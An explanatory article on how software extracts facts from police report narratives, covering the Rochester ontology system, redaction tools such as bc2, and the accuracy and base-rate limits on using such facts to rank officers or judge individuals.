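# Using facts extracted from police reports to rank officers or decide about people, and what human review can do

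## What do police narratives contain, and how does software turn them into facts?

A police report is a police force's official record of an incident. Part of it is a form, with entries called structured fields, such as an offence code, a date or a ticked box. The rest is the narrative, free text in which an officer describes what happened. Computers can easily count and sort structured fields, but narratives used to need a human reader. Software can now turn much of a narrative into database entries that record who did what, to whom and when. Computer scientists call this information extraction, or extraction for short.

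Police analysts want facts extracted from police reports for crime statistics and for finding old cases. Someone could also use these facts to compare officers or to decide something about a suspect or a victim, and a mistake would then affect a particular person. *Ontology for Policing* (Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues, May 2026) describes an extraction system that police analysts in Rochester, New York, built with university researchers, and warns against such uses unless a person reviews the output. How much protection a review can give depends first on what the reports contain and what the software does to the text.

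### The form and the narrative

The Metropolitan Police Academy's *Basic Report Writing* (2023) teaches recruits in Washington, DC, who will read their reports. Supervisors use reports to decide whether an officer needs more training or corrective action, and prosecutors use them to help decide whether to bring a case. Companies, journalists and members of the public can request them. *Problems With Police Reports as Data Sources* (Güss, Tuason and Devine, 2020) also mentions insurers among the later users. People therefore already judge officers and suspects by police reports. Using software to extract facts from the reports changes the scale on which they can do this, and it means they work from a database rather than directly from the text.

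In the United States, the FBI's *2025.0 National Incident-Based Reporting System User Manual* (2025) defines 58 structured fields, which cover the incident, the offence, the property, the victims, the offenders and anyone arrested. Most hold a code from a fixed list, such as 220 for burglary, 23F for theft from a motor vehicle, or 07 for a convenience store in the location field. If nobody knows anything about the offender, the agency enters 00 and leaves the descriptive fields blank. Agencies choose the offence code after a preliminary investigation, and the FBI tells them to report what the police know, regardless of what a court or prosecutor finds. Code 220 therefore means only that the police classified the incident as a burglary.

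Forces elsewhere keep similar fields. Cook, Weir and Humphreys (2025), in *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse*, used one UK force's file of 19,013 domestic-abuse incidents. Its 31 columns included the age, ethnicity and gender of victim and suspect, their relationship, the suspected presence of alcohol, drugs, knives or guns, and whether the police had made an arrest. The last column held the officer's free text. Fields like these are tidier than prose but far from complete. Spence and Crivatu (2025), in *Issues with using police data to investigate offending*, list missing values, wrong categories, vague definitions and a lack of detail among the problems researchers find in crime records.

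The narrative contains most of the information about how and why an incident happened. The Washington academy tells recruits to write it in chronological order and gives them standard labels for the people and things involved: C1 for a complainant, V1 for a victim, S1 for a suspect, W1 for a witness, VEH1 for a vehicle. One of its samples begins "C1 reports that" and describes how S1 smashed a passenger-side car window and took items listed elsewhere in the report. Officers looked for witnesses but found none. A form can record the theft code and the items taken, but the narrative also shows how the thief got at them and that the whole account rests on C1's word.

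If software extracts the smashing but leaves out "C1 reports that", it records an allegation as fact.

The Rochester paper similarly argues for reading narratives, because vehicles, stolen goods, the point of entry and the order of events may appear only in the free text. But a narrative is one person's account, and extraction can at best recover what that officer wrote. Ohio State University (2026), in a guide to measuring disparities in policing, cautions that police administrative data largely reflect the officer's perspective and often lack the context and sequence needed to explain what happened. Washington officers must write their initial reports without first watching their body-camera footage. They also put sensitive details in an internal narrative instead of the public one, so the facts that software can find depend on which one it is given.

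*Prevalence of Mental Illnesses in Domestic Violence Police Records* reports that police narratives in New South Wales contain misspellings, jargon and informal abbreviations whose meaning can depend on context. Narratives also vary in length. The UK force's notes average 46 words, while the Rochester narratives average 237 and run as long as 868.

### Three uses, and one warning

Statistics and search are the least risky uses of extracted facts. For example, *Surveillance of Domestic Violence Using Text Mining Outputs From Australian Police Records* applied software to almost half a million narratives and found an explicit mention of at least one type of abuse in 70.9% of the events. It also compared groups, finding, for instance, that punching appeared for 19.8% of male victims and 16.1% of female victims. One misread report has little effect on such a percentage, and nothing happens to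 anyone because of it. Search is similar, as long as the person searching reads the reports that come up.

To rank or flag officers, someone also has to add up the extracted facts across many reports for each officer. They can then compare the totals, or have the system flag an officer for a person to review when a total passes some limit. An error in these totals counts for or against a named employee.

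Extracted facts can also inform decisions about suspects, victims or complainants, such as whom to investigate, how much danger a victim is in, or whether a complaint looks credible. A single fact from one report may decide the outcome, so a mistake in it may matter more than it would in a total drawn from many reports.

Srbinovska and colleagues intend their system to extract people, things, events, roles and the order of events for case review, police training and investigations inside the Rochester department. They write that nobody should use it for drawing conclusions about investigations, "ranking police officers or deciding about individuals without human review". Read literally, this allows all three uses once a person has looked at the output, and they don't say what that person should look at or for how long.

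The current system could not rank officers because it treats every report as a separate document. To rank anyone, it would have to match mentions of the same person across reports, a task known as entity linking. Better entity linking across reports is the first item on the group's list of future work, so the warning could apply to later versions.

### One sentence through the Rochester system

Take the sentence "The suspect broke the window and stole a wallet", a shortened version of one of the paper's own illustrations.

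The narrative starts as part of a PDF file. The software renders the page as an image and uses Tesseract, an open-source optical character recognition program, to turn the image into text. It strips headers and footers, converts the original capitals to sentence case, and corrects common misreadings, such as a vertical bar in place of the letter I.

The software next redacts the report by replacing identifying details with placeholders. It finds names, addresses, dates of birth and vehicle details using a name-recognition program, a set of text patterns and the report's own structured fields. If the officer had written that John Doe broke the window, the stored sentence would begin with [PERSON_1], and every later mention of John Doe in that report should carry the same label. The sample sentence contains no name, so it stays unchanged. A separate list identifies each person in the report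 by a role-based name, such as Victim_1 or Suspect_Unknown, and a log records the position of every placeholder. These reports have about 25 placeholders each, 16 of them for people.

To identify the actions described, a neural network parses each sentence separately into a graph in a notation called Abstract Meaning Representation. Each verb becomes a node, with a number that marks its sense in PropBank, a catalogue of English verb senses. The sample sentence yields two, *break-01* and *steal-01*. Labelled lines connect each verb to its participants. ARG0 usually marks the doer and ARG1 the person or thing affected. The window is the ARG1 of the breaking, and the wallet is the ARG1 of the stealing. The suspect is the ARG0 of both verbs. The sentence mentions the suspect only once, so the parser uses the grammar to add the second link.

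The graph still speaks in verbs, and police want types of event. So the software maps it onto an ontology, a formal scheme of the kinds of things that exist in a domain and the relations they can have. It looks up each verb sense in VerbNet, which groups verbs into classes by meaning, and then checks the objects in WordNet, a dictionary that records which words name a kind of what. A wallet is property, and stealing plus property gives a theft. In the paper's notation the second half of the sentence becomes

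$$\text{TheftEvent}(e) \land \text{hasAgent}(e,x) \land \text{hasPatient}(e,y) \land \text{Suspect}(x) \land \text{Item}(y)$$

In words, there is a theft *e* in which a suspect *x* stole an item *y*. The system's template for stealing also includes the lack of the owner's permission, because that is part of the meaning of "stole," although the officer didn't mention it.

The first half of the sample sentence is harder to classify. WordNet classes a window as part of a structure, and breaking part of a structure can indicate either forced entry or property damage. The sample sentence doesn't give enough information to tell which. The suspect may have climbed into a house or reached into a parked car, and the paper's fuller version specifies the rear passenger window of a vehicle. A detective would read the next sentence to find out, but the software applies a rule to choose the event type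 and scores how well the evidence supports the result. It agreed with human readers less often on forced entry than on any other detail.

The system then combines facts from the narrative with facts from the structured fields, such as the offence type, and a logic program checks them for consistency. For example, every theft must have a stolen item, and every participant must belong to an event. This check catches malformed records, but a false record, such as one that names the wrong person as the thief, can still pass.

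What about the order of the two events? The software looks for cue words such as "then", "before" and "after", and the sample sentence has only "and". A built-in rule fills the gap:

$$\text{ForcedEntryEvent}(e_f,c) \land \text{TheftEvent}(e_t,c) \rightarrow \text{Precedes}(e_f,e_t)$$

Under one built-in rule, if a case contains a forced entry and a theft, the forced entry came first. That is a sensible guess for most burglaries, but the rule ignores the order of events described in the report. If a burglar pocketed a wallet and then broke a window to get out, and the software classified the broken window as a forced entry, the timeline would wrongly put the window before the theft. The system produced only 102 ordering links across all its reports, and 78.4% of them came from built-in rules like this one instead of the officer's words.

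Finally, each extracted fact links to the sentence that supports it, and the paper calls this an evidence-linked fact. The link is the system's best feature for a reviewer. A reviewer who doubts the theft can read the words "stole a wallet" in the sentence and inspect the graph node and rule that connect it to the fact. The reviewer can also see that a rule produced the timeline, because the graph marks links from rules differently from links that follow the text. But the linked sentence is redacted, so the reviewer needs the original report to find out who [PERSON_1] is or whether two placeholders stand for the same person.

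The group ran the software on 450 Rochester reports from 2014 to 2025, about 107,000 words: 236 larcenies, 138 burglaries, 38 robberies, 31 motor vehicle thefts and 7 cases of stolen property. The software found 6,686 events, or roughly 15 per report. The group chose property crime, a reasonable starting point, because those narratives tend to describe how an incident began and to give useful detail about people, vehicles and objects. The corpus therefore has no category for use of force or for complaints, the reports that anyone judging officers would most want facts from.

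### A classifier that fills in one field

The Rochester system is meant to recover the whole incident. Cook and colleagues sought only one fact from each note: whether the suspect was the victim's ex-partner, current partner or another family member. This field matters because risk factors for repeated abuse differ between these relationships, and important fields in police records are often empty or wrong.

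Their best tool was DistilBERT, a small language model that others had already trained on general text. They trained it further on notes for which officers had filled in the relationship field, using 70% of the data and keeping 30% for testing. The software lowercases a note, removes numbers and punctuation, replaces misspelt words with near matches from a dictionary, and cuts the text into word fragments. The model processes the fragments together, so that "partner" can count differently with "former" beside it, and outputs a raw score *z* for each of the three labels. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

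$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label with the highest probability wins.

To measure how well this works, the study uses two quantities that recur throughout the field. Precision is the share of the system's positive findings that are correct. Recall is the share of the true cases that the system finds. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives (wrong findings) and FN for false negatives (missed cases):

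$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

A system can do well on precision and badly on recall, or the reverse. If it labels only the ten most obvious of a thousand ex-partner notes, its precision may be perfect, but its recall will be close to zero.

DistilBERT reached 83% precision and 82% recall on average, against 70% and 64% for a simple list of keywords. It did worst on current partners, with 73% precision, largely because officers write "partner" or "boyfriend" without making clear whether the relationship is over. The researchers then let the model abstain when its highest probability fell below a threshold. When it classified only the 60% of notes on which it was most confident, precision for current partners rose to 91%. A person could review the other 40%. A plain-language summary from CREST, a British centre for security research, describes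 the same compromise, in which about 60% of records are processed automatically, with errors in about one in twenty, and the rest are flagged for human review.

A reviewer of this system sees a label and a probability, but no link to the words that produced the label. This matters less with notes of 46 words, since anyone can reread the whole note in seconds. A bigger problem is that reviewers are given only the cases in which the model was unsure, so its confident mistakes enter the record unchecked. The model was also scored against what the officer entered in the form, so if the officer ticked the wrong box, the model was counted as correct when it chose the same wrong label.

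This classifier also shows how facts extracted for one purpose can be used for others. The completed relationship field can be used for statistics, but Cook and colleagues also expect it to strengthen safeguarding assessments and inform investigative decisions. An officer who opens a victim's file may be unable to tell that a model with 73% precision filled in the relationship.

### A language model that lists officers

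Both of these systems read reports for the police or with their cooperation. A third project was for Innocence Project New Orleans, which works to free wrongfully convicted people. Officers appear in its case files under many names and in many roles, and it wanted an index of the officers. It worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a team of data scientists in San Francisco, and used large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. *Innocence Discovery Lab* (Ibrahim, Dao and Shah, 2024) describes a collection of more than 300,000 pages of police reports, court transcripts and other documents, some of them decades old.

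Many individual documents were too long for the models of the time, so the software first had to find the relevant passages. It prompted an LLM to invent a document that would show which officers appear and in what role. This text served only as a search pattern, so it could be wrong in every detail. The software cut the real document into overlapping passages, converted them and the invented text into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and selected the 20 passages closest to the pattern. It then prompted the LLM to list the name of each officer in those passages, the context of the mention, and a role, such as lead detective.

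A simpler program that looked for a title followed by a capitalised name, such as "Detective Smith", found about half of the officers in police reports (recall 51.8%, precision 84.5%). In the best test on police reports, which covered five files, GPT-4 named 105 officers correctly, added 2 wrong names and missed 20 (recall 84.0%, precision 98.1%). Another setting of the same model missed only 6 but produced 56 wrong names. These were 2023 models, and a newer one was already doing better when the paper came out. The more lasting limitation is that the scores cover only names, and not the contexts or roles, which describe what an officer did.

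*Using large language models for structured information extraction*, by Ibrahim and Shah, includes an example from a police sergeant's testimony. In the passage shown, a lawyer asks when, if ever, the sergeant took over a murder investigation, and the text breaks off before the answer. The model's entry states that the sergeant took over the investigation and gives the role as "Lead Detective", a label that appears in the model's instructions but not in the passage. The entry may well be right, since the model also received 19 other passages and one of them may hold the answer. Each passage has a file name attached, and in the later version a page number too, but the published code leaves those details out when it joins the 20 texts into one string. The model then writes the entry in its own words without citing a source, so a reviewer who wants to check it has to go back through the passages,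 and perhaps the transcript.

The team also found that asking the same question about the same document gives somewhat different lists each time, so they asked four times and pooled the results. They cared more about recall than precision, because a later check can remove a wrong name but can't recover a missed officer. That is a sound choice for finding leads for lawyers who will then study the case, but it would be a poor one for a list on which every name has consequences.

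The later check depends on entity linking, which means working out who each name refers to. "Detective Tom Jones", "Det. Jones" and "Jones" may all be one man, or "Jones" may be somebody else. Ibrahim and colleagues planned to group mentions by the similarity of their names and contexts, merge each group into one fuller description, and match that to a record in the Louisiana Law Enforcement Accountability Database, which covers about 100,000 officers and more than 40,000 allegations of misconduct. The matches would then point the lawyers to other cases involving the same officers, and to the officers' partners, supervisors and trainees. Ibrahim and colleagues note that "Detective Jones" on its own could fit several records. If the software picks the wrong one, it links a detective to a wrongful conviction he had no part in, and the people who worked with him also come under suspicion.

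## Why do redaction, abbreviations and anonymised references cause errors?

Two detectives called Jones are hard to tell apart even when a police report names them, and many reports give software less information than that. Officers refer to some people only as "S", "the male" or "he", and whoever prepares the reports for analysis replaces names with placeholders to protect people's privacy. Srbinovska and colleagues say that redaction, scanning and abbreviations can make their extraction less reliable, and that descriptions of unknown people may cause confusion. They don't measure how often any of these leads to a mistake, but other studies give some figures.

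### Three sentences and two officers

Imagine an invented report that reads like this after redaction:

> R/O and [PERSON_2] arrived. [PERSON_1] stated S pushed V. He was taken to the ground.

R/O is the reporting officer, here called Park, who wrote the text. [PERSON_2] is her colleague Lee, and [PERSON_1] is a bystander, Cole. Lee took the suspect to the ground while Park was talking to Cole.

Anyone who wants to record this as a use of force needs to know who went to the ground and who put him there. The text offers a pronoun for the one and nothing at all for the other. Software could resolve the pronoun by several rules, each of them sensible in ordinary prose, and they disagree:

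| Rule for "he" | Person chosen | Database entry |
|---|---|---|
| The person mentioned most recently | V | Force against the victim |
| The subject of the previous sentence | [PERSON_1] | Force against the witness |
| The person police would most likely restrain | S | Force against the suspect |

Only the last choice is right, and making it requires knowing how police work, because nothing in the sentence indicates S. Park could have written the same three sentences if S had run off and Lee had grabbed the wrong man, and then that choice would be wrong too. The Rochester software parses each sentence separately, and Srbinovska and colleagues describe no step that connects "he" with a person in an earlier sentence.

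The passive verb doesn't show who used force. It could have been Park, Lee, both, or someone who arrived later. A person who wants a total for each officer can't use an event with no officer attached, but can easily substitute the name of whoever wrote the report, which is on the form. If Lee did the takedown, it is then counted under Park. These mistakes don't cancel out, because an officer who usually writes the reports for a pair is credited with her partner's force as well as her own. Redaction makes the substitution more tempting, since "R/O" is the only label left that clearly means a police officer, while [PERSON_2] could be anyone.

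The Rochester software accounts for first-person mentions of the reporting officer, which helps with sentences like "I took him to the ground". But it also makes an officer who writes plainly about her own actions easier to count than one who writes in the passive.

### When a placeholder goes to the wrong person

A redaction program can miss a name, or replace an ordinary word that looks like one. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, give the example of "Will", which can be a name or a verb. A program can also give John Doe one label and "Johnny D." another, so that one man's actions are split between two people. Or it can give two brothers called Doe the same label, so that one brother's actions are attributed to the other.

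Typing a report entirely in capitals makes it harder to tell names from ordinary words, because the name "Will" and the verb "will" both appear as "WILL". The Rochester software converts the text to sentence case, but that can't restore a distinction missing from the original.

Across the 450 Rochester reports the software inserted 7,295 person placeholders, about 16 per report, while the median report had only four participants. Most people therefore appear several times, and every mention needs the right label. Suppose the software chose each label correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. About 15% of reports would still contain at least one wrong person:

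$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$$

The 99% figure is an assumption for illustration. Srbinovska and colleagues report how many placeholders the software inserted, but not how many were correct.

The best evidence on redaction quality comes from California, where a law requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from narratives without names, explicit mentions of race, or descriptions of skin colour. Walia and colleagues built a program called bc2 that uses the language model GPT-4.1 to redact these details, and prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. To test it, the group requested police reports from across the United States and selected 1,067 from 88 jurisdictions, each with a narrative of at least 250 words. A redaction counted as a failure if it missed a single name anywhere in the narrative.

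| Redaction tool | Narratives with at least one missed name |
|---|---|
| bc1 (2019), text patterns and name recognition | 95.5% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI GABRIEL, running on GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, first version | 11.1% |
| bc2, after corrections | 2.1% |

The group tested its own product and found and fixed bc2's faults partly using the same narratives, so the last figure probably makes bc2 look somewhat better than it is. The figure for bc1 makes that program look worse than it is, because it needed adjusting to each police department and the group didn't do this for the test. Another language model, GPT-5.5, did most of the marking, and the group corrected its results statistically using human labels for 103 documents. Even with those reservations, the difference between the old method and the new one is very large.

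Rochester's redaction uses the old method, but it also uses the structured fields and covers only one department's style. It therefore very likely misses fewer names than bc1 did, though how many fewer is unknown.

A missed name is the failure that matters for privacy, but it may not harm extraction unless the text keeps "Doe" in one sentence and uses [PERSON_1] in the next, which makes him look like two people. Extraction depends more on whether each placeholder stays with the right person, which the California study doesn't test. A narrative would pass even if bc2 had swapped [Suspect 1] and [Victim 1] throughout. The group did encounter this problem in GABRIEL, where it had to fix a fault that arose when the model proposed several pseudonyms for the same person.

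Fifteen California prosecutors' offices recorded why they abandoned race-blind reviews. Their figures in Walia and colleagues total 150 reviews that failed because of multiple suspects or an unclear person, and 751 that failed because the redacted narrative was hard to read, 418 of them in Monterey. These offices had referred about 71,000 cases, so the two reasons account for little more than 1% of them. But these records are incomplete, because prosecutors can report only the confusion they notice, and a narrative with two swapped labels still reads well.

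### Scanning errors

Software often has to read a report from a page image, and a misread character can change the label that identifies a person. Automatic corrections can also produce a wrong label. The Rochester software replaces vertical bars with the letter I, so if the scanner reads the label S1 as "S|", the software changes it to "SI", which is not anyone's label.

Redacting a document before scanning it causes more errors. Many of the reports that Walia and colleagues obtained already had black boxes over the names, which often prevented the scanning software from recognising a continuous line of text and led to further errors in later steps. The team left such documents out of its main test, so the results come from cleaner pages than many outside researchers will receive. Rochester's analysts avoided this problem by working from unredacted files and inserting the placeholders afterwards.

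### Letters with several meanings

Police abbreviations vary between departments and even between documents. The Metropolitan Police Academy in Washington teaches officers to label a suspect or "subject" S1, except in arrest narratives, where an adult is D1, for defendant, and a juvenile is R1, for respondent. RP1 is a person making a report on someone else's behalf. Software that compares the initial report with the arrest report has to recognise that S1 and D1 are the same person, and that R1 is the arrested juvenile, not the person who made the report.

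W usually means a witness, but W/F means a white female. The first version of bc2 didn't consistently recognise such combinations, so Walia and colleagues added them to its instructions. The instructions also list "AM" as an abbreviation for an Asian male, but in "2 AM" it refers to the time. R/O can stand for a vehicle's registered owner or the reporting officer, and a stolen-car report is likely to mention both.

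Some shorthand is used by only a few people. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, studied 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force, which control-room operators and officers had typed while events were still unfolding. Writers developed their own conventions, and several people might add overlapping updates to one log. To protect privacy, the force removed every word that wasn't on an approved list, which researchers built by checking the most frequent words. This removed 81,098 of 1,181,029 words, or 6.9%. It is a cautious way to remove names, because most names are rare. But unusual abbreviations and misspellings are rare too, so the filter would also delete them, and the software would receive text with gaps where the officer had written something meaningful.

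Abbreviations also make sentences harder to parse, and the parser already makes mistakes. The program that draws Rochester's sentence graphs has a published score of 83.7% on SMATCH, a measure of how closely a machine's graph matches one drawn by a person. Srbinovska and colleagues don't give a score for police narratives, where "S pushed V" is a normal sentence.

### Unknown suspects and ambiguous pronouns

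Redaction isn't needed to make a person anonymous, since in many property crimes nobody knows who the suspect is. The Rochester software stores unidentified suspects under labels such as Suspect_Unknown, and a rule keeps them apart:

$$\text{PlaysRole}(x,\text{suspect\_unknown},c) \land \text{PlaysRole}(y,\text{suspect\_unknown},c) \land x \neq y \Rightarrow \text{DifferentFrom}(x,y)$$

Under this rule, if the software lists two unknown suspects, *x* and *y*, in case *c*, it treats them as different people. This prevents it from merging two burglars into one, but the rule cannot check whether the list should have had two entries. If a neighbour saw "a male in a grey hoodie" and an officer later saw "a male carrying a bag", both descriptions may fit the same man, but the software would count two suspects.

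In bc2, Walia and colleagues chose to keep doubts about identity visible by instructing the model to number a placeholder only when it can uniquely identify the person. If a report mentions "victim, victim, and victim", the output is [Victim] three times. A label such as [Victim 2] would hide the uncertainty from later readers.

Interpreting pronouns requires the same restraint, and language models have been poor at it. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, two 2024 models, on 1,930 short sentences that mention two people and then use "he", "she", "him" or "her". In about half, the verb favours one reading, and in the rest both are plausible, as in "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him."

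When the researchers asked only who the pronoun meant, Llama chose the expected person in 90% of the clear sentences but recognised only 4% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o scored 88% and 23%. When told to answer "Ambiguous" where appropriate, GPT-4o caught 83% of the ambiguous sentences, but its accuracy on the clear ones fell to 42% because it called many of those ambiguous too. OpenAI's o3, which is trained to reason at length before answering, had the same trouble, scoring 42% on the clear sentences and 73% on the ambiguous ones. Human readers scored 77% and 78%.

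The errors were also more common in sentences about women. In a version of the test that gave GPT-4o the same instructions as human readers, it chose the expected person in 52% of clear sentences about men and 35% of those about women, while human readers scored 53% and 49%. If the same gap appeared with police narratives, extracted facts about women would be wrong more often than those about men.

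This result may not carry over fully, or at all, to real narratives, which usually contain more clues than these isolated sentences built from templates. There is also little research on this. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) mentions only one earlier study that compares language models with people on this kind of task, and describes the same trade-off.

Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, gave models a short conversation as context, mentioning, say, a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and then asked "Why can it fly?" When only one of the things could fly, every model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. When two could, 81% of GPT-4o's answers in English were acceptable, meaning that they covered both candidates, expressed doubt or asked which one the user meant. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the figure was below 13%. Asking for simple language made the models commit to an answer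 almost every time. An extraction prompt that requires one name for one database field may well have a similar effect, though the study didn't test that.

### Events with nobody in the actor's place

Srbinovska and colleagues found an ARG0 (usually the doer) in 29.8% of their 6,686 events, an ARG1 (usually the person or thing affected) in 78.8%, and both in 23.4%. They say ARG0s are less common because officers often state what an action affected more explicitly than who did it.

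An empty actor field is correct in some of the other 70%. An officer who doesn't know who broke a window may write "The window was broken," which has no actor. Some verbs never take an ARG0. PropBank treats the person who arrives as the ARG1 of *arrive-01*, so "R/O arrived" has no ARG0 even though it is clear who arrived. The software also turns phrases that give a location into graph nodes, and these have no actor. Other gaps must be errors, where the narrative identifies the actor but the software missed them. The paper reports only the total, so the number of errors is unknown.

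This hardly matters for statistics about stolen goods, but it matters a great deal for judging officers or suspects. Those judgements depend on knowing who acted, and the actor is the role this system fills least often.

### Does redaction make later analysis worse?

Whether redaction causes errors depends on whether the task requires keeping track of people. In *Closing the Gap* (2020), software that finds medical concepts in clinical notes did slightly better after patients' identities were removed, probably because placeholders make the text more uniform. A model can also judge what kind of case it is reading without knowing who is who. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained models to predict whether a case at the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation, then tested them on redacted documents. These had contained 86 names and other private details on average,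 yet the models' scores fell by at most three points out of 100.

Telling people apart is harder. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of redaction on a test of reasoning over long texts. GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when every person or place kept its own numbered placeholder, about the same as with the original names. The score dropped to 0.58 when only a category such as "city" remained, and to 0.52 when one generic marker replaced every redacted item. Part of that drop may come from the scoring method, because the researchers restored the original names in the answers before scoring them, which is impossible when all the names share one marker. The results still support Rochester's choice of numbered placeholders over black boxes.

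Even with numbered placeholders, the same model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on a test that requires combining facts from several documents. This is a reason to worry about combining facts about a person across redacted reports, although the test questions are about public facts, not police work. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference.

### What the Rochester evaluation measured

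Srbinovska and colleagues checked the software's output by asking six reviewers to read five redacted narratives, one from each crime category. The reviewers answered nine questions about each narrative, such as how the incident came to police attention, whether anyone forced entry, and what the thief took. When most reviewers agreed on an answer, the researchers compared it with the software's.

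The software matched the reviewers on forced entry in two of the five narratives (40%). The reviewers reached no clear answer on the point of entry in any narrative, so there was nothing to compare. The software agreed with them 100% of the time on the stolen items and on whether the narrative gave a time. It also scored 100% on how the incident began and on which kinds of participant the narrative mentions, but the first result rests on only three narratives and the second on two.

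Five narratives are too few to establish an accuracy rate. Even if they were a random sample, the standard 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 5% to 85% for a result of two out of five, and from about 48% to 100% for five out of five. The paper doesn't give these intervals. The evaluation covers about 1% of the reports.

A larger obstacle is the lack of a reference corpus, a set of reports in which people have marked every event, every participant and the order of events. Without one, nobody can say what share of the 6,686 events is correct or how many the software missed. Srbinovska and colleagues acknowledge this and say their evaluation focuses on whether readers can trace each fact to its source.

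One question was about which kinds of people the narrative clearly mentions, such as a victim, a suspect or an officer, but none covered who did what to whom, which is the hardest part. Because the reviewers read the redacted text, they also couldn't have noticed a placeholder attached to the wrong person. Rochester supplied the original reports, so the group could have measured the effect of redaction directly by running the software on both versions and comparing the results.

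### A confidence score that barely reacts to "not"

The software gives each event a confidence score between 0 and 1, and 54.1% of events scored at least 0.80. Srbinovska and colleagues chose the score's weights themselves and call the score an "exploratory heuristic", not a learned probability, so a score of 0.92 doesn't mean the event has a 92% chance of being right. To justify reading it that way, someone would have to check many events that scored about 0.9 against a reference corpus and find that about 90% of them were correct.

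The score starts from a raw total:

$$c_{\text{raw}} = b + g_{\text{lex}} + g_{\text{struct}} - p$$

Here *b* is a starting value for the kind of event, *g*<sub>lex</sub> rewards a verb that the software found in its dictionaries, *g*<sub>struct</sub> rewards a verb and object that fit an expected pattern, and *p* is a penalty for ambiguity, uncertain language or negation. If one of the software's typing rules applies, the final score mixes this evidence with a fixed value *r* that belongs to the rule:

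$$c = 0.7\,r + 0.3\,c_{\text{raw}}$$

with the raw total first limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The paper works through an event in which someone kicks a door. It starts at 0.55 as a core part of the incident, gains 0.25 for the dictionary match, 0.25 because kicking suggests damage, and 0.15 because a door is part of a structure. That makes 1.20, which the software caps at 0.98 for this kind of rule. The rule's own value is 0.85, and a bonus of 0.03 rewards a specific rule:

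$$0.7(0.85) + 0.3(0.98) + 0.03 = 0.919$$

The software subtracts 0.12 when the officer expresses doubt with words such as "possibly", and 0.35 for a negation in a core event, such as a statement that it didn't happen. The first row below is the paper's example. The other rows are new calculations from the paper's published weights, not output from the software, and assume that the same rule still applies.

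| Sentence | Raw total | After the cap | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S kicked the door | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.919 |
| S possibly kicked the door | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.919 |
| S did not kick the door | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.880 |
| S possibly did not kick the door | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.844 |

Adding "possibly" doesn't change the score, because the raw total is still above the cap after the penalty. A denial lowers the score by 0.039. All four sentences therefore count as high-confidence forced entries. They would still count without the cap and the bonus, which belong to the worked example and not the general formula, with scores of 0.895, 0.895, 0.850 and 0.814. (Like the paper's example, these calculations leave out a small deduction for verbs with many meanings.) This happens because the rule fixes 70% of the score, so the evidence can't lower it very far.

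Negation affects the scores of police actions even less. Outside the core events of a crime, a negation lowers the raw total by only 0.10, and therefore the final score by at most 0.03 when a rule applies. If the software had a rule for officers using force, "R/O did not strike S" would score almost the same as "R/O struck S".

The score reflects only how well a verb and its object fit a type of event. An event can therefore score 0.919 even if its actor is wrong or missing. A reviewer who checks only the low scores would miss these errors.

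### What a better model can fix

Newer language models reduce some of these errors. The clearest case is the fall in missed names from bc1 to bc2, part of which Walia and colleagues achieved by revising the model's instructions to fix mistakes found in testing. A capable model can read a whole narrative at once, match "Johnny D." to John Doe, and use a later sentence to work out who an earlier pronoun refers to. It also seems possible to train models to recognise ambiguity, since Ellinger and Groh improved a small model considerably with 1,388 examples of better and worse answers. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that the same model can show quite different awareness of ambiguity depending on whether it has to answer a question or analyse the question itself. This suggests asking the model "Does the text make clear who did this?" before asking who did it.

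However, police forces may not have the best models, because sensitive data often has to stay on secure computers. Relins and Birks had a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model with 8 billion parameters. The model's answers changed from one run to the next, and it found signs of vulnerability more often than human readers did. They describe its errors about individuals as "frequent and unpredictable".

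No model, however good, can recover what the text doesn't contain. Suppose two different incidents, A and B, would lead an officer to write exactly the same words *t*. A program that reads only *t* can't tell them apart, and its chance of being right can't exceed

$$\max\big(P(A \mid t),\, P(B \mid t)\big)$$

If the suspect is the one on the ground in nine out of ten reports that read like Park's, the best possible program will choose the suspect every time and be wrong about one in ten. It may estimate those odds correctly, but nothing in the reports identifies the exceptions. A stronger model will also explain its guesses more convincingly, which makes the wrong ones harder to spot.

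The missing facts may exist elsewhere. The unredacted report would show that [PERSON_2] is Officer Lee. Body-camera footage or a separate use-of-force form might show that Lee took the man down, and Park could say so if asked. Until someone checks these sources, the accurate database entry for the third sentence is a takedown with both people unknown.

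## Can extracted facts be sound in statistics and wrong about one person?

If software credits Park with a takedown that Lee carried out, both officers' records are wrong, but the department's total is still right because the database counts one takedown. Other mistakes do change the total, such as when software reports an event that the narrative doesn't describe. Analysts can estimate how many such mistakes there are and adjust the total, but the estimate doesn't show which records are wrong.

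### Ten thousand narratives

Suppose a police force uses software to search 10,000 narratives for an event, such as a threat with a knife. The base rate, meaning the share of narratives that describe the event, is 2%. The software finds 90% of those narratives and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Event described | Event not described | All narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
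| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are right, a precision of 27%. False flags outnumber true ones because 9,800 narratives could be flagged wrongly and only 200 could be flagged correctly. The software classifies 94.9% of all narratives correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly.

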